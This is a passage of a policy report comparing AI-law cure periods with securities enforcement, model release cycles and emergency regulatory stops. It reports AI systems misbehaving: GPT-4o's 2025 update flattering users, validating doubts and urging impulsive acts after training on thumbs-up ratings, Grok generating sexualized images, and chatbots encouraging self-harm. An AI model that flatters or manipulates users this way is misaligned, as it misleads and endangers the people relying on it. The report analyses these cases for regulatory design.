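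Regulators kept sending letters after the right to cure ended. In September 2025, California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint sweep of businesses that appeared to ignore the Global Privacy Control (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Announces Joint Investigative Privacy Sweep*, 2025). The states asked them to comply immediately. None of the three had to wait 30 or 60 days before acting, so they could warn companies and still have the option to sue.

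It is less clear whether regulators now pursue different violations. Oregon has so far focused mainly on incomplete notices and broken request forms, according to the law firm Stoel Rives' guide *Oregon Privacy Compliance in 2026* (2026). But the guide covers more than two years of enforcement, most of it before the cure right expired. Penalties have grown in California, where one fine in 2026 was $12.5 million, about ten times what Sephora paid. The end of the cure right probably made large penalties easier to impose, but California's regulators also had several more years of experience by then.

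None of these states has published compliance rates from before and after the change. Comparing those rates would be the best available test of whether a permanent right to cure encourages companies to wait for a cure notice before complying. Virginia, Texas and Utah have kept the right, so researchers could also compare the privacy notices of similar companies across states. But large companies often write a single privacy notice for the whole country, which would hide some of the difference.

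### What followed the letters to AI companies?

Attorneys general from different states have used joint letters to pressure AI companies. In late 2025, a bipartisan group of 42 demanded that major AI companies adopt better quality control and other safeguards for chatbots. Tong, who signed, said that the race to be first was putting children's health at risk. In January 2026, California's letter and the joint letter from 35 attorneys general put similar pressure on Musk's company over Grok.

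No state gave up its right to sue by signing these letters. The letters can also go out within days, because the signatories don't have to prove anything first. But they depend on the company's cooperation. X had already announced both of its main restrictions when the 35 attorneys general wrote about Grok, so their letter can't have caused those restrictions. The letter also didn't settle the matter, since Oregon and Virginia still sued in November.

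The effect of the letter from the 42 attorneys general is harder to judge, because Connecticut's 2026 report describes the demands but not how any company answered. The state continued its chatbot investigation and asked for a separate law on chatbots, even though its officials believe existing privacy and consumer laws already apply to them. State Senator James Maroney, who supported that effort, said legislators had not anticipated the harms of companion chatbots when they passed the privacy bill four years earlier (*Attorney General Tong Releases Updated Report on Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2026), a press release from the attorney general).

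The Texas AI act has an even thinner record. As of early December 2026, 11 months after the act took effect, no cure notice or lawsuit under it appears to be public. The state's largest AI case, against OpenAI, relies on other laws. Texas may have sent notices privately, as New Jersey did for a year before a law firm asked to see them. If a company cured a violation within 60 days of a notice, the public might never hear about it, so the lack of public cases doesn't show whether the act is working well or going unenforced.

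## How does securities law combine warnings with immediate stops?

The SEC has separate powers to warn companies and to stop misconduct, and issuing a warning doesn't oblige it to delay a stop. An investment firm may get 30 days to answer a letter about weak controls, while the SEC can suspend trading in a stock without telling the company first. Trading software can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before the SEC could send a letter, so the SEC also requires brokers to set automatic limits before they trade. States could copy much of this for AI, but the automatic stops depend on data and controls that AI regulators mostly lack.

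### Deficiency letters

SEC examiners inspect brokers, investment advisers and funds routinely, even if nobody has complained. WilmerHale's *New Handbook, Familiar Playbook* (2026), a law firm's summary of the SEC's latest guide to these examinations, describes the usual stages. Staff announce the examination, request documents, interview people and hold an exit conference. If they found problems, they send a deficiency letter that lists them and asks for corrections. The examined firm typically has 30 days to reply, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026).

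A good reply makes a lawsuit against the firm less likely but does not rule one out. Waystone's *What SEC Examiners Are Looking For* (2026), a compliance consultancy's notes from an SEC outreach event, reports that a firm's response can matter as much as the original problem. Before deciding whether to refer a firm for enforcement, officials may consider whether it found the problem itself, corrected it and cooperated.

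Old figures suggest that most firms with deficiencies never faced enforcement. COMPLY, a compliance company that cites SEC budget documents, reports that about 72% of examinations in fiscal 2016 found a deficiency. It put the share of examinations that led to an enforcement referral at 11% around the same time.

These examinations also help the SEC find violations early. The Texas AI act sets up no similar inspections.

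### Wells notices

A Wells notice comes much later, when staff have investigated and intend to recommend charges. They name the charges and the types of relief they want, such as a penalty or an injunction, and invite a reply. In his *Keynote Address At The 25th Annual A.A. Sommer, Jr. Lecture* (2025), SEC chairman Paul Atkins defended this process as a safeguard against plain mistakes and extreme legal theories, and said that replies change the course of some cases.

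A Wells notice gives no immunity. Answering one can be risky because the SEC may use the reply against the recipient in later proceedings, according to Fortune (2025).

Recipients ordinarily have four weeks to reply, and staff should schedule any meeting within four weeks after that. Together the two steps can take 56 days, almost as long as the cure periods in the Texas and Colorado AI laws. However, the SEC can skip them. Atkins gave the example of a continuing fraud, where staff may need to get to court before the money disappears. Staff then have to explain to the commissioners why they sent no notice, which leaves a record of the decision without delaying the case.

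Since 2010, Congress has also given SEC staff 180 days after a Wells notice to either file a case or tell the enforcement director that they won't, with extensions available in complex cases. The deadline is weak, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the SEC may still bring a case after missing it.

### Cure periods on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have fixed cure periods for companies that no longer meet their listing standards. Nasdaq, for example, requires a minimum share price of $1. If the closing bid price stays below that for 30 business days in a row, Nasdaq notifies the company, which then has 180 days to fix the problem, normally by keeping the price at $1 or more for 10 business days in a row. Companies on Nasdaq's lowest tier may get another 180 days.

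These cure periods are long, but a low share price rarely causes a sudden new harm. Investors also learn about the problem quickly because the company must disclose the notice within four business days, whereas a cure notice under the Texas AI act can stay private.

Nasdaq's rules specify which problems get a cure period. For some, such as late financial reports, the company must first submit a plan to fix them. For others, including serious concerns about the public interest, Nasdaq can move to delist the company at once. Nasdaq has also become stricter about repeated problems. A company can raise its share price with a reverse split, which merges several shares into one. Under changes made in early 2025, a company whose price falls below the minimum again within a year of a reverse split gets no new cure period. The Texas AI act has no such limit on repeated cure periods.

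### What the SEC changed in 2025 and 2026

Atkins has promised companies more warning, but mainly for technical violations. In a September 2025 interview with the Financial Times, he said the SEC would notify businesses of these violations before "bashing down their door", according to Reuters' *SEC to notify businesses of technical violations before taking action, FT reports* (2025). He complained that the agency used to shoot first and ask questions later. In the same interview, he said the SEC would leave people who steal from investors "naked, homeless and without wheels", according to the law firm Constantine Cannon.

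Atkins therefore separates honest mistakes from fraud, much as Colorado's AI law does and the Texas act does not.

The SEC took a similar approach to examinations. Atkins said they should not be a "gotcha" exercise, and WilmerHale's *SEC Division of Examinations’ Fiscal Year 2026 Priorities* (2025) predicted that firms might have more opportunities to avoid enforcement by fixing problems promptly.

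In February 2026, the SEC revised its Enforcement Manual, the guide its staff follow in investigations, for the first time since 2017. Cooley's *Updated SEC Enforcement Manual Emphasizes Engagement and Transparency* (2026) describes the main changes to the Wells process:

- Staff will send a Wells notice "in most cases". The earlier manual did not specify how often they should.
- The reply period is two weeks longer, which will probably change little because staff generally granted extensions before.
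- Staff should tell recipients about important evidence they may not know of, and make reasonable efforts to let them see the investigation file.
- The enforcement director's office must approve each notice.

Cooley also notes that staff now need a majority vote of the commissioners to open a formal investigation and issue subpoenas. For 15 years, the enforcement director could approve this alone. Until the vote, staff must rely on companies to hand over information voluntarily, which could add more delay than the two extra weeks for a Wells reply.

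None of this amounts to a right to cure. The Manual is not a formal rule and creates no enforceable rights, as Troutman (2026) points out. In *SEC Enforcement Division Revises Its Playbook*, Canellos, Choe and colleagues (2026) say its four-week period applies only "in the absence of timing constraints". The group, which includes two former heads of the enforcement division, thinks the revisions mostly codify existing staff practice. It also warns that the approval requirement could slow investigations if the director's office reviews every case in detail.

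Meanwhile, the SEC has brought far fewer cases. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) gives these totals for fiscal years, which end on September 30:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Civil penalties ordered | $2.1 billion | $7.2 billion ($1.3 billion after the SEC's adjustments) | $343 million |
| Money returned to investors | $345 million | $262 million | $731 million |

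Enforcement actions fell by 40% in two years. Actions against public companies fell by 71% in fiscal 2026 alone, according to Randall's *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (2026). The new Wells rules can't explain most of the decline, because it began before the SEC adopted them. Atkins and his enforcement director also say they don't measure success by the number of cases.

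It is too early to tell whether companies comply less as a result. Hodgkins, in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, objects that the SEC enforced preventive rules for decades before it began to put fraud ahead of technical violations. A missing control may look technical until something goes wrong, as it did at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker. The SEC still enforces these rules, and WilmerHale lists recent cases over the safekeeping of clients' assets and the protection of their data.

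### Stops that need no warning

Under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the SEC can suspend trading in a share without first getting a court order, holding a hearing or proving a violation. In September 2025, it suspended trading in QMMM Holdings, a Hong Kong advertising company, because unknown people on social media appeared to be pushing up its share price. In fiscal 2026, the SEC ordered 13 suspensions over suspected manipulation of Asia-based companies' shares, compared with 348 enforcement actions (SEC, 2026).

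The SEC can suspend trading in a company's shares for no more than 10 business days at a time. It once kept a suspension going for over a year by issuing one order after another, but the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the agency could not keep renewing a suspension for the same reasons. The effect can last longer for shares that don't trade on an exchange, because brokers generally must check current information about the company before quoting prices again.

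The SEC can also order a broker, investment adviser or other regulated firm to stop a practice while a case continues. These temporary cease-and-desist orders ordinarily require notice and a chance for a hearing first, but the SEC can skip both if they would be impracticable or against the public interest. A firm that had no hearing can request one within 10 days. The SEC has rarely used this power and usually goes to a federal court instead.

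A court can grant a restraining order and can also freeze the defendant's assets so that money is left to repay victims. WilmerHale's comparison of the SEC's main results has no figure for asset freezes, so it's hard to tell how common they are.

Automatic halts are faster still because nobody has to decide to impose them. Exchanges pause trading in a single stock if its price stays stuck at the edge of a permitted range, and they halt the whole market if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls too far.

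| Measure | Test | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Trading suspension | The SEC considers it necessary for the public interest and the protection of investors | Up to 10 business days |
| Temporary cease-and-desist order | The violation is likely to cause significant loss of assets or harm to investors, or substantial public harm, before the case ends | Until the case ends, unless the SEC or a court lifts it |
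| Asset freeze | In New York's federal courts, evidence that supports an inference of a securities violation | Usually until the case ends |
| Single-share pause | The price stays at its limit for 15 seconds; for most large companies the limit is 5% above or below the recent average | 5 minutes, with possible extensions |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | 15 minutes at 7% or 13%; the rest of the day at 20% |

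Market-wide halts are rare, though exchanges used them four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Pauses in individual stocks are much more common. On the chaotic morning of August 24, 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds.

The stops that rely least on human judgment are generally the shortest. A computer that detects only a falling price can't distinguish a software fault from bad news, so it pauses trading for a few minutes while people look for the cause. An asset freeze can last for years, but a judge has to examine evidence first, and the defendant can challenge the freeze.

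### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital traded shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The SEC explained how this happened in its October 2013 order against Knight.

Knight had updated the program that sent its orders to stock exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused the signal that had once switched this function on, so customers' orders activated the old code when the market opened. It kept sending orders because it no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough.

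While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, Knight's software made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, which left the company with several billion dollars' worth of positions it hadn't meant to take. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them.

Knight's first rollback attempt made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started running the old function too. A quick stop would have helped more than a quick repair because nobody yet understood the fault.

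The failure cost Knight about $10 million a minute. Even a one-day cure period would have been 32 times as long as the incident. The exchanges' tools were also a poor fit, because suspending 154 stocks would have stopped everyone from trading them when only one broker's software was faulty. The New York Stock Exchange later cancelled trades in six stocks with especially large price swings, but most of Knight's trades stood.

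The SEC fined Knight $12 million on October 16, 2013, more than 14 months after the failure. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had lost. Other brokers may have taken it as a warning, but it came too late to limit the damage.

### Controls before trading begins

The SEC had adopted a rule for this kind of failure in 2010. Under rule 15c3-5, known as the market-access rule, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that check orders before they reach the market. A notice sent after a fault begins would almost always arrive too late. The controls must:

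- block orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit
- reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition
- block orders that would break rules that apply before a broker enters an order
- let only authorized people and systems trade

The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions. It must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

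Knight was the first company the SEC penalized under the rule. It had limits on some of its trading, but no adequate check at the last point before orders left its system. It had not linked the account that collected the unwanted shares to an automatic capital limit. The SEC also criticized Knight's procedures for installing and testing new code.

So the rule was already in force and did not prevent the disaster. Knight also had an unusually strong reason to be careful, since most of the loss was its own money. An AI company may have less reason, because much of the harm from its product falls on other people. A similar rule for AI would probably need inspections or tests before release, instead of relying on a company's assurance that its controls work.

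### How well does the comparison hold for AI?

Exchanges have much better information than AI regulators. They process every order on their own markets, and a public feed shows trades in listed shares within seconds. Even for Grok's public pictures, researchers had to rely on samples and AI classifiers. Most chatbot conversations are private. The company may have records, but an attorney general normally has to demand them and wait.

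Exchanges also have central control, so they can halt trading in a share for everyone or disconnect a single broker. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has similar control, which X used when it restricted Grok. A state regulator can't restrict the chatbot directly and must persuade or order the company to do it. If people have downloaded a model and run it on their own computers, even its developer can't switch off their copies.

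AI harms are also harder to measure than trading losses. Knight could announce an estimate of its losses the next day, and a broker can set a capital limit in dollars before trading starts. There is no agreed unit for the harm in a deepfake or a conversation that encourages self-harm. A company could count sexualized images per hour and pause the image tool above some number, which might have caught the Grok surge early. The same method would probably miss a chatbot that isolates a teenager over ten months, because no single day would look unusual.

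Brokers must also register with the SEC before doing business, and they can lose that registration. Neither Texas nor Colorado requires AI developers in general to hold a licence, so a rule like 15c3-5 would need another way to identify the companies it covers and check their controls before they release a product.

The SEC's slower emergency powers are easier to transfer to AI enforcement because they rely on people to weigh evidence. The SEC suspended trading in QMMM over suspicious social media posts without first measuring investors' losses. An attorney general could similarly take screenshots of Grok's pictures to a judge within days, if the law allowed a request for interim relief before the cure period ended.

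## Does a 30- or 60-day cure period fit the way AI models are updated?

A 30- or 60-day cure period does not fit the way AI models are updated very well. Developers can switch off a feature or return to an earlier version within about a day, so 60 days is far more than they need to stop most harm. But retraining a model, or rebuilding the software behind loan or housing decisions, can take longer than 60 days. The largest developers also release a new model about every two months, so the version that prompted a notice may be out of date before the cure period ends.

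### How often do developers release new models?

The table below follows one line of models from each of three large developers: OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The last OpenAI date comes from endoflife.date, a list of software releases that volunteers maintain. The other dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), Google's release notes (2026), and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

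| Line of models | Releases in 2026 | Days between releases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus | 4.6 (Feb 5), 4.7 (Apr 16), 4.8 (May 28), 5 (Jul 24), 5.5 (Sep 22) | 70, 42, 57, 60 | 57 |
| Google's Gemini Flash | 3.5 (May 19), 3.6 (Jul 21), 3.7 (Aug 13), 3.8 (Sep 2) | 63, 23, 20 | 35 |
| OpenAI's main GPT models | 5.4 (Mar 5), 5.5 (Apr 24), 5.6 (Jul 9), 6 Astra (Sep 3), 6.2 Astra (Nov 17) | 50, 76, 56, 75 | 64 |

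Suppose an attorney general had sent a notice about the newest model in one of these lines on a random day between the first and last release shown. In 53% of cases, the developer would have released a successor before a 30-day cure period ended. For a 60-day period, the figure is 93%.

Each company also sells several model lines at once. In September and October 2026, the three companies released a total of 11 general-purpose models, not counting restricted models or specialized ones for images, speech and science.

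A new release doesn't always remove the old version. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.1 available to business customers for exactly a year. But Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, and by October 8, 56 days later, it was automatically sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An app built on the older model would have started giving the newer model's answers even if its developer changed nothing. Google plans to do the same with Gemini 4 Argon on December 15, 63 days after its launch, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

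### Changes between releases

A product's behaviour can also change while the model keeps its name. Developers have several faster ways to do this:

- **System instructions** are text that the developer adds to the start of every conversation. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI rewrote them to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).
- **Settings** control things like how long a model works on a question. OpenAI changed the thinking time of GPT-5.2 on January 10, February 3 and February 4. The first change lowered one setting by accident, and OpenAI corrected it 25 days later.
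- **Snapshots** are slightly different versions of a model. OpenAI offers other businesses a model called "chat-latest", which follows whatever ChatGPT is using. It switched to a new snapshot on May 28, June 24, August 6 and October 7.
- **Filters** are separate programs that check requests and answers. Anthropic runs them on Claude Fable 5 both when a request arrives and while the model is writing.

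The two-month interval in the table therefore reflects only the slowest kind of update. Between two Opus or GPT releases, a company can change its chatbot many times, and some of those changes take only hours.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively flattering, and withdrew the update in less than a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

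| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Begins releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Finishes releasing it |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concludes that the model is not behaving as intended; changes the system instructions late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | Begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

The fault came from several changes that had each looked beneficial but caused problems in combination. During training, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

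OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, but none of its formal tests measured flattery. The automated test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the test results and user feedback were favourable. It later said this was "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

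The episode lasted about five days, so a 60-day cure period would have been 12 times as long. OpenAI reduced much of the harm within hours of recognizing it, just by changing the model's instructions. It seems reasonable to expect similar speed from any large developer that runs its model on its own servers and has kept the previous version.

But OpenAI did all this without receiving a legal notice, so the case doesn't show how fast an unwilling company would move. The test users had preferred the flattering version, and a company that cared only about short-term ratings might have kept it. A mandatory cure rule would have given that company 60 days before the state could ask a court to intervene.

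### What could a company do to cure a violation?

OpenAI used two fixes in the GPT-4o case, and developers have others. In the table below, the times for instructions and rollback come from that case, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Fix | Time needed | Side effects | How well it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the feature | Minutes to hours | Lawful users lose it too | As long as it stays off |
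| Change the system instructions | Hours | May alter unrelated answers | Poorly; users may find ways around the new text, and a later edit may drop it |
| Roll back to the earlier version | About a day | Loses the update's improvements | Until a later update brings the problem back |
| Add or tighten a filter | Days | Blocks some harmless requests | Can outlast a change of model, but misses requests its makers did not foresee |
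| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | May change other behaviour | Potentially very well, though later training can weaken it |

The quickest fixes may not cover every place where people use the model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, changes to the instructions in Anthropic's own apps do not apply to its API, which other businesses use to build Claude into their products. So a developer could fix its own chatbot with new instructions and truthfully report the fix, while the same model kept failing in other companies' apps. Grok's website similarly kept producing sexualized images after X had restricted Grok's account.

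A filter can cover every route to the model, but it will also block some legitimate work. In September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging customers for certain requests that its filters blocked before the model wrote anything. It did this only in categories where it had measured few false alarms, such as biology, which suggests that false alarms are more common in other categories. A filter added as a cure can itself do some harm, for example by wrongly blocking a nurse's question about an overdose.

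Rollback works best if the company notices the problem early. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The rollback was easy because little else had changed. If a company discovers a fault after three further updates, a rollback may also undo security fixes, and customers may have rebuilt their products around the newer version.

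Retraining is slower, but companies can use a temporary fix in the meantime. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and 57 days later released a version of GPT-5 Instant trained to recognize signs of mental distress more accurately, though the retraining itself may have taken less time. Before that release, OpenAI had been directing sensitive conversations to slower models that handled them better. Under a single 60-day deadline, it would be unclear whether that temporary measure counted as a cure or the company also had to finish retraining.

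### Do the fixes last?

A fix can fail because the company misunderstood the problem or because a later change undoes it. In the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI weakened its existing safeguard against flattery while trying to improve other things. Curing a fault in one model also doesn't guarantee that its successor will be free of similar ones. In March 2026, OpenAI fixed a less serious bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images, and in September it fixed another image-processing bug in two GPT-6 models, though the two bugs may be unrelated.

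Waymo's robotaxis provide clearer evidence of a fix that didn't fully work. Their software sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus that was letting children on or off, then drove past while its red lights were still flashing. The federal road safety agency began investigating in October 2025. The following table shows what would have happened if it had sent a notice with a 60-day cure period on the same day:

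| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | October 17 | The agency opens its investigation |
| 19 | November 5 | Waymo writes to reassure the Austin school district about software updates |
| 31 | November 17 | Waymo updates the software |
| 54 | December 10 | Waymo notifies the agency of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles |
| 60 | December 16 | The hypothetical cure period ends |
| 87 | January 12 | A Waymo vehicle is involved in another school bus incident |
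| 89 | January 14 | Another incident occurs, with a bus on a special-needs route |

The dates of the recall and the January incidents come from the NTSB, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents. By day 60, four weeks before the next known incident, Waymo could have documented a software update and a formal recall. Under a law like the Texas AI act, it would then have had a good argument that it had cured the violation.

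Waymo seems to have believed that the November update worked. It said its vehicles now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district's lawyer wrote that five of 19 violations in Austin had come after Waymo's reassurance of November 5, in a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. By mid-January the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. If the five added to the count were all new incidents, ten of the 24 came after the reassurance.

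These counts don't show whether the update reduced the rate of violations, because we don't know how many stopped buses the vehicles met before and after it. Waymo could be right that its vehicles do better than people. But the law requires drivers to stop for every stopped school bus, so a vehicle can do better than the average driver and still break the law.

The district had suggested a simpler fix. It asked Waymo to stay off the roads on school-day mornings and afternoons, when school buses were running. This would have prevented the violations at once, even if no one understood the software fault, but passengers would have lost the service at those times. Waymo refused because it considered its software fixes sufficient. A company that is allowed to choose its own cure will often prefer one that keeps its product running, even if it is less certain to work.

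### What if the notice describes an old version?

A company could argue that a violation ended when it retired the version at fault. This argument would be strongest if the notice had named only that version, so a careful attorney general would describe the product and the behaviour, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm when a teenager mentions it. The Texas AI act doesn't require the notice to give a version number, and the attorney general may not know it. OpenAI, for example, did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle.

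Even with a broader description, the state may still lack evidence. It may have tested a model in August that the company replaced in September, and it can't assume that the new model fails in the same way. Records can also disappear. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5.2. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days, the ones that prompted the notice may be gone before a 60-day cure period ends, unless the state has told the company to keep them.

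It is also unclear what happens if the new version has the old fault. The state could treat this as a failure to cure and sue. The company could call it a new violation and ask for another notice. Texas sets no limit on the number of cure periods, so a company that releases a new model about every two months could in theory be in a cure period most of the time.

The written statement that Texas requires limits this tactic somewhat. If the next model has the same problem, the state could argue that the company breached its statement, and the act also penalizes such breaches. A vague statement would be harder to breach, so the attorney general has good reason to insist on details.

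### How can anyone prove that the fix works?

The state can check a missing privacy notice by reading a web page once. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so one good answer proves very little. Suppose a company sends its repaired chatbot 300 random requests of the kind that used to cause trouble, and it handles all of them properly. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

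0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

So at the usual 95% confidence level, 300 perfect results still can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%. In general, if a system passes n random tests without a failure, the highest rate that remains plausible is roughly 3 divided by n. For a service that receives a million such requests a day, this means:

| Random tests passed without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
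|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate could be far lower, even zero. A large developer can also afford to run 30,000 automated test requests. But neither the Texas nor the Colorado AI law sets a maximum failure rate, so a company can't tell in advance how many tests would be enough. A rate of 0.1% might be acceptable for a chatbot that sometimes omits a required disclosure, but hardly for one that helps people make sexual images of children.

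The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real requests. People who want a prohibited image will reword their request until something works, and random tests will not capture this. Tests can also miss problems they were not designed to measure, as OpenAI learned when GPT-4o passed a large set of tests that did not cover flattery. The results apply only to the version tested. If a company tests its chatbot on day 20 and updates it on day 40, the statement it submits on day 60 describes a version it has already replaced.

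Showing that a fix has failed is much easier than showing that it has worked. In late January, Grok still fulfilled about two-thirds of the Reuters reporters' requests. At that rate, an investigator who made five attempts would have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. A small state office could therefore catch the worst false claims of a cure in an afternoon, but it would need much more help to confirm that a real cure had worked.

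### Harm that an update can't reach

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run the model. OpenAI did this with two models in August 2025, and Google released two Gemma 4 models in April 2026. If such a model turns out to violate the law, the developer can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but it can't recall existing copies or make users install the correction. Users can also run the model without the developer's filters.

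The violation is then at least partly uncurable, so Colorado could sue at once, while Texas would still have to wait. But a developer could argue that it cured its own violation by ending distribution.

California has dealt with a similar question for data breaches. Section 1798.150 of its Civil Code lets people sue for a set amount of damages when a company's poor security leads to the theft of certain personal data. They must first give the company 30 days' notice, and if the company can cure the violation and does so in time, they can't claim those damages. But better security after a breach "does not constitute a cure with respect to that breach", because it only protects customers from later thefts.

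The same reasoning applies to many AI harms, including the Grok images that were already online when X restricted the feature. But the Texas and Colorado AI laws have no equivalent sentence, so a company in either state could argue that a cure only requires preventing future violations.

### When is 60 days too short?

A company may need more than 60 days if it has to rebuild a system that makes decisions about people. Suppose the lender from the earlier example, whose software wrongly rejects 20 applicants a day, buys that software from a developer. A plausible schedule for a lasting repair might be:

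1. The developer finds the cause in 15 days.
2. It corrects the data and retrains the software in 25 days.
3. It tests for new errors and for bias against other groups in 20 days.
4. The lender installs the new version and checks it against its own records in 30 days.

This adds up to 90 days, even if nothing goes wrong. A 60-day deadline would fall just as the developer finished testing, so the developer might be tempted to skip the tests. It could also add a crude correction, such as approving more people from one group, which might create a different violation.

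Developers' practices suggest that moving customers to another model can take two months or more. Anthropic gave customers 60 to 62 days in each of the retirements it announced in 2026, and OpenAI allowed six months for a group of speech transcription models. Moving takes time partly because a new model can break existing products. For instance, code written for Claude Sonnet 5 can fail on Claude Sonnet 5.5 in five ways.

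However, the lender doesn't have to keep using the faulty software during the repair. It could switch the software off on day 3 and have its staff review applications by hand, though that would be slow and expensive. The software would then wrongly reject about 60 people after the notice, compared with 1,800 if it ran for all 90 days. So 60 days may be too short to repair the software, but it is much longer than the lender needs to stop the harm.

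## What emergency powers have regulators used against AI systems?

Data protection and road safety regulators have stopped or restricted AI products within days or weeks of a problem, without giving the company a cure period. Italy ordered the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data two days after first writing to it. California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road 22 days after one dragged a pedestrian. These measures worked best against companies that needed a permit or had a local office. Italians could still use DeepSeek's website, for example, because the company had no presence in Italy and denied that European law applied to it.

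### Seven cases compared

The table counts the days from the event or inquiry that seems to have prompted each regulator to act.

| Case | Legal basis | Days from trigger to stop | What the measure covered | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy, 2023 | Temporary limit on data processing | Unclear | All use in Italy | 140 days, until Italy agreed to lift it on conditions |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Temporary limit on data processing | 10, from a data breach | All use in Italy | 29 days, until OpenAI made changes |
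| Cruise, California, 2023 | Suspension of permits | 22, from a crash | Cars without a safety driver | Cruise never resumed driverless service there |
| Meta, Brazil, 2024 | Preventive order by the privacy regulator | 6, from a new privacy policy | AI training on personal data | 59 days, until Brazil approved a compliance plan |
| Grok, Ireland, 2024 | Urgent court application | 93, from the start of the data use | AI training on 12 weeks of posts | Permanent, by agreement |
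| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Definitive limit on data processing | 2, from a request for information | All use in Italy, though the website stayed up | No end date |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Regulator's recommendation | 15, from an inquiry | New downloads | 72 days, until DeepSeek made changes |

In five of the six cases with a clear starting date, the stop came before a 30-day cure period would have ended. But regulators chose to hurry in these cases, so the timing doesn't show how fast they usually act. Ofcom's investigation of Grok, for example, has been much slower.

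The choice of starting date also makes some of the regulators look faster than they were. ChatGPT had been available for four months when Italy acted, and most of the alleged violations dated from its launch.

### Italy's limits on data processing

Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a national authority temporarily or permanently limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, with no fixed waiting period. A chatbot has to process what people type, so a ban on processing Italians' data amounts to a ban on serving them.

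In urgent cases, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, may issue an order alone, and the board ratifies it afterwards.

The Garante used this procedure on February 2, 2023 against Replika, a chatbot that users can set up as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the case began with press reports and preliminary checks. The authority was concerned that Replika had no way to verify users' ages and gave answers unsuitable for children. Luka, the American company behind it, blocked access from Italy through its app and website.

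On March 31 and again on April 26, Luka asked the Garante to lift the order. The Garante agreed on June 22, on six conditions. These included an age check at registration and a "cooling-off" period to prevent a child who had been turned away from immediately trying again with a different date of birth.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, moved faster against ChatGPT. On March 20, 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI fixed it, but on March 30 the Garante's president ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The order took effect when OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done to comply. OpenAI blocked Italian users and met the Garante's board by video on April 5.

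The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met seven conditions by April 30. The main ones were to:

- explain how it used personal data to train its models
- let people object to this use and correct or delete false information about themselves
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data
- ask Italian users for their age and turn away those who said they were under 18

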